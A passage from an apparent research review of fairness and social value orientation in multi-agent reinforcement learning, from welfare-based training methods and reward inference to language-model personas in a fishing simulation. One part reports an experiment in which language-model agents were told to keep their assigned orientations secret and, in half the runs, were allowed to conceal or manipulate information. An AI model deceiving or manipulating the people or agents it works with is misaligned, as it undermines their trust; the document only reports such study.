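In job scheduling, FEN divided the resource far more equally but lowered its use by six percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable because the resource stands idle while one agent leaves and another arrives. In the ghost-hunting task, fairness did not reduce the total, which was slightly higher, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

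Agents whose reward was the worst-off agent's return ate fewer ghosts than randomly moving agents, which ate 84. That return was almost always near zero, so most agents' actions had no effect on their reward. A welfare function that describes a good outcome can therefore be a poor training signal.

In Jiang and Lu's third task, five agents each make a different part of a product. FEN agents completed 48 products, compared with 9 to 23 for agents with the other objectives. But the number of products equals the number of parts made by the least productive agent, so the task itself rewards equality.

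### SOTO

FEN aims for a low coefficient of variation, but Zimmer and colleagues object that this does not guarantee efficiency. Their method, SOTO, maximises a welfare function directly. It also distinguishes agents from users, the people or places whose returns matter, so one agent can serve several users.

SOTO estimates how much an action helps each user and weights that estimate by how much welfare would rise if the user's return went up slightly. With the Gini function, this weight depends only on the user's rank. Zimmer and colleagues used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which give the worst-off user slightly more weight than all the others combined. With nine users, the worst-off counts 256 times as much as the best-off, so the objective is close to the minimum return.

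Each agent has two policy networks. The self-oriented network learns to serve the agent's own users. The team-oriented network learns to raise welfare, and takes as input the self-oriented network's recommendation and how well neighbouring agents' users are doing. Agents act on the self-oriented network at the start of training and gradually switch to the team-oriented one, completing the switch halfway through. An agent whose users are badly off can then copy the self-oriented recommendation. This arrangement gave higher total returns and more equality than training a single network on the welfare function.

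SOTO with the Gini function achieved both a higher total and more equality than FEN among the ghost hunters. Zimmer and colleagues also tested it on traffic lights at nine simulated intersections, some much busier than others. SOTO achieved the lowest waiting times, while selfish agents did worse than a fixed light cycle. Fairness apparently did not increase waiting times here, plausibly because a queue at one intersection soon affects its neighbours. FEN had the longest total waiting time of all the methods, although its coefficient of variation was lower than that of random switching.

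The last task was sharing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. A fixed rule that gave every computer the same allowance had the lowest coefficient of variation but a lower total bandwidth than SOTO.

### Learning to maximise the Nash product

Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with the highest average Nash welfare per episode is computationally hard, even when the agent knows exactly what each action does. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible goods among people, into a reinforcement learning task in which the agent sees one item at a time and chooses who gets it. A policy with close to the best Nash welfare would also give a nearly optimal division, and no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimal division unless P = NP.

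Maximising the Nash welfare of average returns is much easier, because the agent can give an item to each of two people with probability 1/2, which counts as half an item each. This removes the indivisibility that makes the other problem hard.

Per-episode fairness also requires an agent to remember who has already received what. Fan and colleagues give an example in which chance first gives one of n users a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and everyone else gets 1. An agent that remembers who got the first reward leaves that user out, so everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, it picks the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone gets nothing, and the Nash product is zero.

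Welfare Q-Learning stores a separate estimate of future reward for each user. It adds these estimates to the rewards users have already received and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The paper claims that the stored estimates always converge, but the proof seems to have a gap. The proof requires small differences between two sets of estimates to shrink with each update. However, options worth (1, 4) and (4, 1) to two users have the same Nash product, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent from one option to the other and change each user's stored value by about 3.

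The algorithm still did well in two small simulations where one agent served several users or goals. In a taxi game, it had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The agent trained on the best weighted sum had the highest total and the lowest Nash welfare, because it kept serving the easiest routes. In a game about collecting gold, gems and swords, Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50. An agent trained on a weighted sum switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance.

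Mandal and Gan studied how much welfare an agent loses while learning how its environment works. Their upper bound on the total loss grows exponentially with the number of users for the Nash product, but does not depend on that number for the minimum or the Gini function. Part of this difference comes from the units, because the product of n returns can reach Hⁿ if each return can reach H. When each bound is divided by the highest value its welfare function can take, the bounds differ only by a factor of n. The relative loss could still be severe when users compete for a fixed total, because the best achievable product is then far below Hⁿ.

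### Choosing the fairness objective later

All these methods fix the welfare function before training. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) instead train one network for many sets of Gini weights, so that a user can pick the weights afterwards. The weights apply to ranks rather than to named objectives, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) describe the same function once sorted. A user can therefore choose how strongly to favour whichever objective is doing worst, but cannot favour a particular one.

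Three versions of the method achieved higher Gini welfare than existing multi-objective methods in tasks that involved protecting two endangered species, gathering resources and choosing advertisements for seven products. The simplest version ignores past rewards, the second takes them into account, and the third also randomises its actions.

Siddique, Li and Cao also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a method finds a wide range of good trade-offs. In resource gathering, it was 17.5 for Envelope, the method they built on, 16.9 for the simplest fair version and 24.4 for the last fair version. Adding fairness did not noticeably narrow the choice of policies. They argue that randomising can make a policy fairer, but this holds only for average returns. If a coin toss decides whether two agents receive (10, 0) or (0, 10), their average returns are (5, 5), but one agent still gets nothing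 in each episode.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for adding fairness to a trained agent. A second network learns to estimate how much each action would add to Gini welfare, given the rewards so far. When the agent acts, the method multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with this estimate. The original policy stays unchanged, but the method needs separate records of performance on each objective.

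In the species task, the adjusted agents had the most equal populations and a competitive total. The results were much weaker in a game where one agent harvests four crops. The table shows results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Agent | Total reward | Best crop | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same, adjusted after training | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
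| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 203 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total by 15%, but one crop still supplied 90% of it and the worst crop supplied almost nothing. The adjustment probably did little for balance because multiplying a tiny probability usually leaves it small, so an agent that almost never visits a crop will still seldom visit it. Training directly for fairness gave a much better balance but reduced the total by 31% from its original level. It was also unreliable, since agents trained on the Gini function with A2C, another standard algorithm, still collected almost everything from a single crop.

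### Getting selfish agents to act fairly

A fair objective affects only the agents that train on it. In the job-scheduling task, a FEN agent uses the resource between 18% and 28% of the time. A selfish newcomer could occupy it permanently, since two agents cannot stand on the same square. Zimmer and colleagues therefore limit their method to cooperative systems, in which one designer controls every agent.

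*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves the agents selfish and gives them a reason to act fairly. In each round of its games, a mediator picks one agent to lead, which is an advantage, and the others respond to the leader's choice. The mediator tries to maximise the worst-off agent's return and takes past rewards into account, so an agent that leads fairly is more likely to lead again.

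In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that cooperates earns 2 and its follower earns 1, while a leader that defects earns 3 and its follower loses 2. An episode lasts four rounds, which gives two players the following returns.

| Who leads and what leaders do | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player always leads and defects | 12 | −8 |
| Players alternate and defect | 2 | 2 |
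| Players alternate and cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| The same, but the leader defects in the last round | 3 | 7 |

The last row shows a weakness of relying on future leadership, since a leader in the final round has no later rounds to lead. The mediator therefore threatens to transfer reward away from a leader that defects in that round. Defecting earns only 1 more than cooperating, so threatening a transfer of more than 1 is enough, and if the threat works, the mediator never has to make the transfer.

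With this mediator, groups of two and four agents reached the best possible result for the worst-off agent in a version of Chicken and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fixed leaders, strict alternation and voting all did worse. Without the threatened transfer, agents sometimes defected at the end.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report only the worst-off agent's return in these comparisons, but the payoffs suggest that fairness did not lower the group's total return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair earns a total of 3 in a cooperative round, against 1 after a defection. In their resource-collection game, the fair resource gives each of two players 4, while the unfair ones give one player 5 and the other 1. The fair choice has the highest total in every game, so the experiments do not show what the mediator would do if equality lowered the total. The method also needs agents to accept the mediator's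 authority, and its design assumes that followers maximise only their immediate reward.

### Altruism and fairness in each agent's own reward

A designer can also put a welfare function into each agent's own preferences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this for two agents with the formula

utility = [α × (own return)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

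The share α is the weight an agent gives itself, so w = 1 − α. The exponent ρ sets how much the agent dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1, the agent has no concern for inequality, and the formula is the weighted sum used throughout this report. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as this setting, which contradicts its own formula.) As ρ falls towards 0, the formula approaches a weighted Nash product, and as ρ falls towards −∞, it approaches the minimum. The next table uses α = 0.3, the value in the main experiments.

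| Own return, other's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0, 20 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 20, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

With ρ = 1, the agent would ideally give its partner everything. With ρ = 0.2, it still accepts having less than its partner but strongly resists ending up with nothing. The agents apply the formula to expected future returns instead of the reward at each step, because two agents rarely eat at the same moment.

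The main test was a two-player version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows averages over ten runs. Its equality figures are converted to the score used in earlier sections, which cannot fall below 0.5 for two players.

| Training reward | Collective return | Equality score | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 0.67 | 0 |
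| Team reward | 180 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.89 | 9 |

Under the team reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. Agents with both preferences shared the cleaning and collected 72% more apples, although they spent only slightly more time cleaning in total. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned α and ρ for it, while the team reward has no such settings.

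Lowering α alone led the agents to clean more, but at very low values they stopped sharing the work and rewards equally. Lowering ρ alone barely changed the total amount of cleaning but made the division of work and rewards more equal. This suggests that altruism in Cleanup mainly affected how much the pair cleaned, while fairness affected how they divided the work.

Fairness mattered much less in Harvest, where even selfish pairs had almost equal returns. The combined preferences gave a collective return of 720, against 580 for a team reward, but this comparison appears to use only one random seed. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference. An extreme value of −10 helped somewhat, but the agents still overharvested.

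All the agents in these experiments had the same preferences, so it is unclear how they would fare with a selfish partner. The formula offers some protection at ρ = 0.2, because an agent with almost nothing gains a lot of utility from its first few apples. But the formula does not make cooperation depend on the partner's behavior, and the paper notes that these agents tend not to punish free-riders.

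## When others' rewards or orientations are hidden

The prosocial training rewards described so far all use the other agents' rewards as an input. A designer who trains the whole group in simulation can copy these rewards from one agent to another. Even in Baker's experiments, where agents were unsure who shared rewards with them, the training program had this information. Outside a simulation, these rewards are often unavailable. Two car manufacturers have no reason to tell each other what their cars optimise, an agent may have a private goal, and a person has no reward signal to copy. An agent meant to care about such partners has to estimate what they want. If it also needs to predict their behaviour, it has to estimate how much they care about others.

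### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replace the missing signal with the agent's own experience. During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. It then does the following:

1. It trains a network to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
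2. It feeds another agent's observations and action into this network. The output is the reward it would have received in the other agent's place.
3. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent, with older rewards counting for less. Some versions add a look-ahead, which is the future reward the agent would expect from the other's current position.
4. It uses the totals in an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence (a weight on the others' average) or inequity aversion.

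The agent can add the resulting term to its training reward. Or it can leave its reward unchanged and modify the policy update so that the agent repeats actions that coincided with unexpectedly good outcomes for others.

The estimates are accurate only if all agents get the same reward for the same event, the observations show that event, and the agent making the estimates has experienced a similar event. An agent that only cleans would gradually forget the reward for an apple, so each agent keeps retraining on its own past rewards.

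The three test games were Escape Room with five agents, Clean Up with five and Commons Harvest with seven. In Escape Room, each agent chooses at each step between staying put, pulling a lever and going to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. The table compares selfish agents with two other groups that shared the same type of preference, one using true rewards and the other using estimated rewards. Figures are averages over eight seeds that were not used to choose the settings.

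| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, worst-off agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

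Agents thus learned to cooperate without access to anyone else's reward. In Harvest, benevolent agents did better with true rewards, but a single agent ate about 560 of the 657 apples. Reward estimates were also least reliable in this game, because the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what the network learned. A control group that ignored the others and trained on a rescaled version of its own reward collected 302 apples, so part of the improvement over selfish agents in Harvest may not come from concern for others.

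Hiding the rewards does not seem to explain the more equal results in Clean Up. When benevolent agents added the estimates to their training reward instead of using them in the policy update, they collected 1,512 apples and the worst-off agent got nothing, which is similar to the result with true rewards. The comparison between self-referenced inequity-averse agents and those with true rewards is also uneven, because only the self-referenced agents had the look-ahead. Without it, an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, and if it dislikes being ahead, it stops eating. The look-ahead roughly doubled the self-referenced agents' harvest, so without it they would have collected fewer apples than the agents with true rewards.

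In Escape Room, the same three agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. The inequity-averse agents then shared the job of pulling the lever, and the worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1. But their total return fell from 17 to about 13 because they did not coordinate on who would pull. In groups where each agent pulled at the first step with probability 0.35, exactly three did so only 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently. In a similar test, replacing the private ledgers with a shared ledger of true returns barely changed the total, which suggests that better estimates would not have solved the problem.

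### When the agents differ

Mohamed and colleagues tested what happens when agents value things differently by giving two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 per apple. The worst-off agent ended up with more when agents were self-referenced than when they used true rewards (101 versus 1 for benevolent agents, and 224 versus 117 for inequity-averse ones). However, even the agents using true rewards did not respond to the difference in values. In every group, the two agents given 2 per apple ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. The test therefore cannot show how much harm a wrong estimate does.

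This also violated the assumption only mildly, since every agent still wanted apples. If a partner instead lost reward by eating apples, a self-referenced agent would still leave apples for that partner and count this as a benefit to it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events.

When agents could see only 15 × 15 squares of the map, the reward estimates remained accurate, and benevolent agents that used them in the policy update collected about as much in Clean Up as before. The inequity-averse agents, however, collected nothing. The look-ahead caused this, since adding it to agents with true rewards also reduced their harvest from 573 to zero.

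The limited view also makes the method harder to use when the agents have different owners. An agent that sees the whole map can work out what another agent sees by shifting its own view, but one that sees only its surroundings needs the other agent to send its observations during training. A manufacturer that keeps its car's objective secret may not want to share the car's camera data either.

### Working back from behaviour to rewards

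In the earlier *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent also used its own values to judge another agent's position, to avoid harming that agent. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allowed agents to have different goals. In one of its games, two agents each had a target colour hidden from the other, and both gained when either collected coins of its partner's colour. Agents that used their own policy to infer the partner's colour learned to collect those coins, while the comparison agents collected them no more often than coins that neither agent wanted. The method works when the possible goals form a short, known list.

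Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Their learner first fits values Q that make the other agent's actions look like good choices. It then recovers the reward for an action as the value of that action minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

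inferred reward = Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′).

The learner rescales the inferred rewards to match the size of its own and trains on a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the other agent changes with the situation:

w = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−cρ)).

Here ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the other agent's prospects are better than the learner's, and c is a constant the designer chooses. With c = 2, the weight is 0.5 when prospects are equal, 0.12 when the other agent is far better off and 0.88 when it is far worse off. This weighting keeps the learner from sacrificing itself out of sympathy, for example by letting a predator eat it. The other agent follows a fixed policy, so it cannot learn to exploit the learner's concern.

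Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that walks from A to B, which may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A. Inferring the wrong reward can matter a great deal for a sympathetic agent. The 2023 preprint of *EMOTE* reports that in one game the 2022 method failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed.

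EMOTE gets a single answer by assuming that for everything the other agent values, there is something the learner values about as much. If the learner collects red pellets and the other agent collects green ones, a network learns to redraw the green pellets as red, so that the learner would act in the redrawn scene as the other agent did in the real one. The learner then applies its own values to the redrawn scene. The assumption is weaker than assuming identical rewards, but the answer still depends on it and will be wrong if the other agent cares much less about green pellets than the learner does about red ones.

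### One action, several motives

Inference becomes harder when the other agent may itself be altruistic, because its behaviour then reflects both what it wants and how much it cares about others. Suppose a driver can slow down to let another car merge. This costs the driver 2 seconds and saves the other 6. Three quite different drivers would all yield:

- An altruist at w = 0.5 values yielding at −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.
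- A selfish but cautious driver thinks that not yielding carries a 1% risk of a crash, which would be as bad as losing 500 seconds. Yielding avoids an expected loss of 5 at a cost of 2.
- A selfish driver who expects repayment sees a 50% chance that the other car will return the favour at the next junction and save it 6 seconds. Yielding brings an expected 3 at a cost of 2.

An observer who explains yielding by SVO alone will conclude that all three drivers have a weight above 1/4, or an angle above 18°, although two of them have an angle of 0°. The observer can tell the drivers' motives apart only by seeing them in a different situation.

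| Driver | Original situation | No risk of a crash | Other car leaves before the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Yields | Yields | Yields |
| Cautious | Yields | Does not yield | Yields |
| Expects repayment | Yields | Yields | Does not yield |

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that each maximise their own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, so λ is the tangent of the SVO angle. They prove that an observer who sees each agent in two different groups can recover every agent's λ exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant. For example, a cook might pass ingredients to a colleague because the cook likes passing them or because the colleague benefits. Pairing the cook with someone who has no use for the ingredients separates the two explanations.

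The two groups must differ enough in how partners respond to the agent's actions. The proof also assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, care equally about all partners and have reached an equilibrium in which they are more likely to choose better actions but still make mistakes. Expected repayment fits this model only if the state includes a record of past favours.

In random three-player games, the method that did best with four observed groups had an altruism error of 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Its error rose to 0.352 when it observed only one group. Another method did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), but it had the advantage of assuming the same kind of equilibrium that Villin and Dimitrakakis used to generate the data. It was also less reliable in four-player games.

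They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The program inferred each chef's rewards from the chefs' behaviour, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that could be set to give any weight to the remaining chef's rewards. With data from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner given its true rewards. With MAMQL, an existing method that used data from one pair, raising the weight did not make the chef better off and sometimes made it worse off, so a high weight on wrongly inferred rewards can do harm.

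Knowing a partner's orientation may also have little effect on an agent's behaviour. When agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) faced a cooperative partner, learning about that partner raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% at an empathy weight of 0.4, and only from 1.8% to 2.2% at a weight of 0.2.

### Estimating drivers' orientation from their movements

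Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate SVO so that a self-driving car can predict whether a human driver will make room for it. They use the weighted sum with cosine and sine from the start of this report. The rewards depend on things like delay, comfort, progress and distance from other cars, and inverse reinforcement learning sets their relative importance from recorded human driving. The estimation then works as follows:

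1. The program takes a range of candidate angles for the other driver.
2. For each angle, it computes a Nash equilibrium of the game between the cars, which gives a predicted path for each.
3. It compares the predictions with the path the driver actually took. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. It uses the most likely angle to predict the driver's next movements, plans the car's own path accordingly, and repeats the process as new observations arrive.

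Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic, taken from NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements on Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The table shows mean squared errors in predicted position relative to this baseline, and their square roots, which are closer to a typical error in distance.

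| Model of other drivers | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles that keep their lane | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Players in a game, all selfish | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| The same, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| The same, with angles updated during the interaction | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The reported 25% gain therefore means about a 13% reduction in typical distance. Most of the gain comes from adding SVO, since the game with selfish drivers improves on the baseline by only 5%. The reward functions also came from NGSIM data, so the gain could be smaller on other roads.

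The evidence on turning is much weaker, because Schwarting and colleagues tested left turns across oncoming traffic only in simulation. Two selfish cars drove on, an altruistic third car slowed down, and the self-driving car turned through the gap. The simulated drivers followed the same model that the self-driving car used to predict them, so the test shows that the planner works when the model is right, but it doesn't show whether people turn or yield as the model predicts.

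Better predictions also do not show that the angle measures a driver's concern for others. In one recorded merge, a driver looked selfish at 2 seconds, more prosocial at 5 seconds while dropping back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. A lasting trait, such as the one the slider measure is meant to capture, would not change that fast. The driver may instead have noticed the merging car late or slowed down to avoid a crash.

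Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). The two groups are unlikely to differ in disposition. A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, and if the reward function underweights that pressure, the estimated angle will make the driver look more competitive than they are.

Timing also limits the method. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate until the cars began to affect each other. It then quickly approached the true value, but drifted away from it after the merge. The car therefore gets its best estimate of a driver's angle late, when it has little time left to plan.

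### Later work on driving

Several later systems keep the social value orientation angle but estimate it differently. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) treats it as a hidden parameter that sets how a driver weighs their own reward against the average reward of adjacent vehicles. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) computes it in real time from the two agents' movements, including how far a driver's speed differs from the human average.

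*SocialTraj* (2025) updates its estimates of drivers' orientations from whichever past movements seem most informative. In its example, a car travelling at 16 metres per second moves into a lane where another car is doing 7. Both drivers are first estimated to be near 0°, and when the faster car brakes after about a second, its driver's estimate shifts partway towards cooperation. But a selfish driver closing in at 9 metres per second would also brake, so the example does not distinguish cooperation from caution.

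*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish reckless drivers, who care little about themselves or others, from selfish ones, who care a lot about themselves. An angle gives only the ratio between two weights, so it cannot show whether both are small. The paper therefore puts concern for oneself and concern for others on separate scales. It also argues that drivers cannot see where others want to go, so they can realistically care only about others' safety and comfort.

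A designer can also avoid estimating people's orientations. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats human drivers' SVO as unknown and relying on their altruism as unsafe. It makes the automated cars altruistic instead, and they learn to work together and influence human drivers in ways that benefit traffic as a whole. People who learn that these cars make room for others could take advantage of them.

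## Language-model agents with assigned or measured orientations

A researcher can assign a language model a social value orientation by describing it in the prompt, for example as prosocial with an SVO angle of 25°. The model then plays a game as this persona. The researcher can also omit the persona and measure the orientation expressed in the model's answers to the slider items.

Neither assigning an orientation by prompt nor measuring one changes the model itself. An agent trained at w = 0.5 has learned from many episodes in which its partner's losses lowered its own training reward. A model given a prosocial persona receives no reward for acting prosocially. It uses what it learned about generous people in earlier training to produce what such a character would plausibly do. That training may also have left habits that the persona doesn't override. A persona is quick to write and works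 even on models the researcher cannot retrain, but its effect depends on the prompt.

### Elected leaders on a shared lake

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested personas in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. Eight agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the 100-ton limit. At the average factor of 2, the group can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 6.25 tons each, and the lake will refill. The simulation ends after six months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons.

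In groups with elections, four agents were candidates and the other four were voters without an assigned orientation. Faulkner and colleagues chose a category for each candidate, then drew an angle uniformly at random from the slider measure's range for that category. The altruistic range stopped at 90° and the competitive range at −45°.

Balanced groups had one candidate from each category. Other groups replaced the competitive candidate with a second prosocial one, or the altruist with a second individualist. Each candidate's prompt described all four categories and gave the candidate its own angle and category, with instructions to keep both secret.

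Each month, every candidate proposed a fishing policy and the voters chose between the proposals. The candidate with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The winning policy guided everyone's fishing but was not binding. Only the winner saw what each agent had caught, and it reported on the catches before a group discussion. Agents were instructed to be honest in half of the simulations and allowed to conceal or manipulate information in the other half.

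Faulkner and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the best models. They also ran GPT-4.1 in groups of 20. They tested each of these four setups with both honesty instructions, which made eight settings and 640 simulations. For comparison, some groups had no leader and others had one permanent leader with a persona.

They report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. The next table shows their published results averaged over the eight settings.

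| Leader | Total catch (tons) | Months survived | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Permanent, individualist | 141 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 | 0.74 |

By these averages, elections raised the catch by 43% and survival time by 58%, which is less than the headline figures. The method of averaging may explain part of the difference. Averaging the percentage gains from each setting gives 122% for survival time, though still only 45% for the catch. Leaderless groups of 20 always emptied the lake in the first month, so surviving a few more months is a large percentage gain.

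The benefit of elections also varied between models. Under the honesty instruction, leaderless Gemini groups already survived 5.9 months on average but fished so little that they caught only 114 tons. Elections raised their catch to 213 tons without making them survive longer. When GPT-4.1 agents in groups of eight were free to deceive, elections made almost no difference. These groups caught 133 tons and survived 3.3 months with elections, compared with 127 tons and 3.4 months without them.

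In all eight settings, groups with a permanent prosocial leader survived longer than groups that held elections. They also caught more in seven settings and shared the catch more equally. Faulkner and colleagues find that groups with elections caught 16.7% more in total than groups with permanent leaders, but their average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, whose groups nearly always emptied the lake in the first month. Elections are therefore most useful, as they also point out, when a group doesn't know its candidates' orientations and might otherwise be stuck with a bad leader.

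Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive candidates often got none. But in balanced groups, other agents still referred to competitive candidates about as often as to prosocial ones, with no statistically significant difference.

The effect of the elections themselves is harder to determine. In the groups of eight, four members had personas when the leader was elected, one when the leader was permanent, and none when there was no leader. Altruistic and prosocial candidates usually caught less than 6.25 tons a month, which preserved fish whoever was in charge. Competitive candidates had the opposite effect. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates would show what voting adds.

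The experiment also doesn't show whether the exact angle matters, because each prompt named and described the category too. Taken literally, an angle of 45° in a group of eight would make an agent give each of the other seven only a seventh of the weight it gives itself. The prosocial leaders' restraint therefore probably came more from the description, which mentioned doing well together and ensuring fairness, than from the number.

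### Too much restraint

Altruistic personas sometimes led groups to fish too little. Groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive and had a permanent altruistic leader survived all six months but caught only 103 tons, only slightly more than they could have caught by emptying the lake in the first month. The leader took less than a ton a month, and the group averaged about two tons a month per agent.

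*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar problem in another resource game, where agents need their harvest to survive. It compares groups of altruists, groups of selfish agents and evenly mixed groups over ten runs of up to 50 rounds. When resources were plentiful, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved.

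The best orientation for a leader also depends on the game. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* assigned SVO angles to players who had to balance their own goals against maintaining a colony on Mars. According to Faulkner and colleagues' summary, less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they put more pressure on others to contribute.

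### Giving language models the slider items

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the slider items in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* to test whether models answered in line with an assigned persona. They asked eight models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, to describe a person with a given orientation, pretend to be that person and then answer the six items. Some prompts also asked the model to state a goal first. Nearly all the models matched the prosocial persona well but did worse with the altruistic and competitive ones. GPT-4 came closest to the target angles overall.

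The prosocial persona may have looked easy because the models already tended to answer that way. The study scored each model as 60 minus its distance from the target angle. A model that always chose equal payoffs, whatever its persona, would score about 52 on the prosocial test and 10 on the competitive one. Measuring how much a persona changes a model's answers also requires knowing how the model answers without it.

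Some answers may also reflect confusion rather than a preference. In a published example, a model playing an altruist chose 85 coins for itself and 50 for the other person, but its explanation described giving the other person 85. It could have done so at no loss to itself, because every option gave it 85 coins.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that language models mostly show prosocial tendencies on SVO tests, but it cites only one study for this. Newer results are more mixed. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider items to eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They switched off step-by-step reasoning and calculated scores from the probability each model assigned to each answer. Average scores ranged from individualistic to prosocial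 and depended on how the researchers presented the items.

Listing the same nine options in reverse order lowered scores on average, especially for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano, but raised the score of GPT-5.4. A stable preference would have produced the same score in both orders.

Scores also tended to be higher when the prompt asked a model to predict a participant's choice rather than make its own. Most models changed only slightly, but GPT-5.4 moved from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. These differences are weaker evidence of instability, because someone can consistently prefer one option and expect other people to choose another.

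*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applied SVO categories to 360 samples of agents' written reasoning in a game about a shared resource. In every version of the game, agents in subordinate roles reasoned more prosocially than those in charge. The role may change the agents' motives, or agents with less power may simply have more to gain from cooperation.

### Whether the score predicts behaviour

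Saponara and colleagues then had the models play both versions of the Centipede Game described earlier, in which two players take turns passing or ending the game. Among people, games had tended to end later when players had higher SVO scores. Across the eight models, the slider score had no detectable relation to how they played, but a correlation as modest as the one usually found in people would be very hard to detect with so few models.

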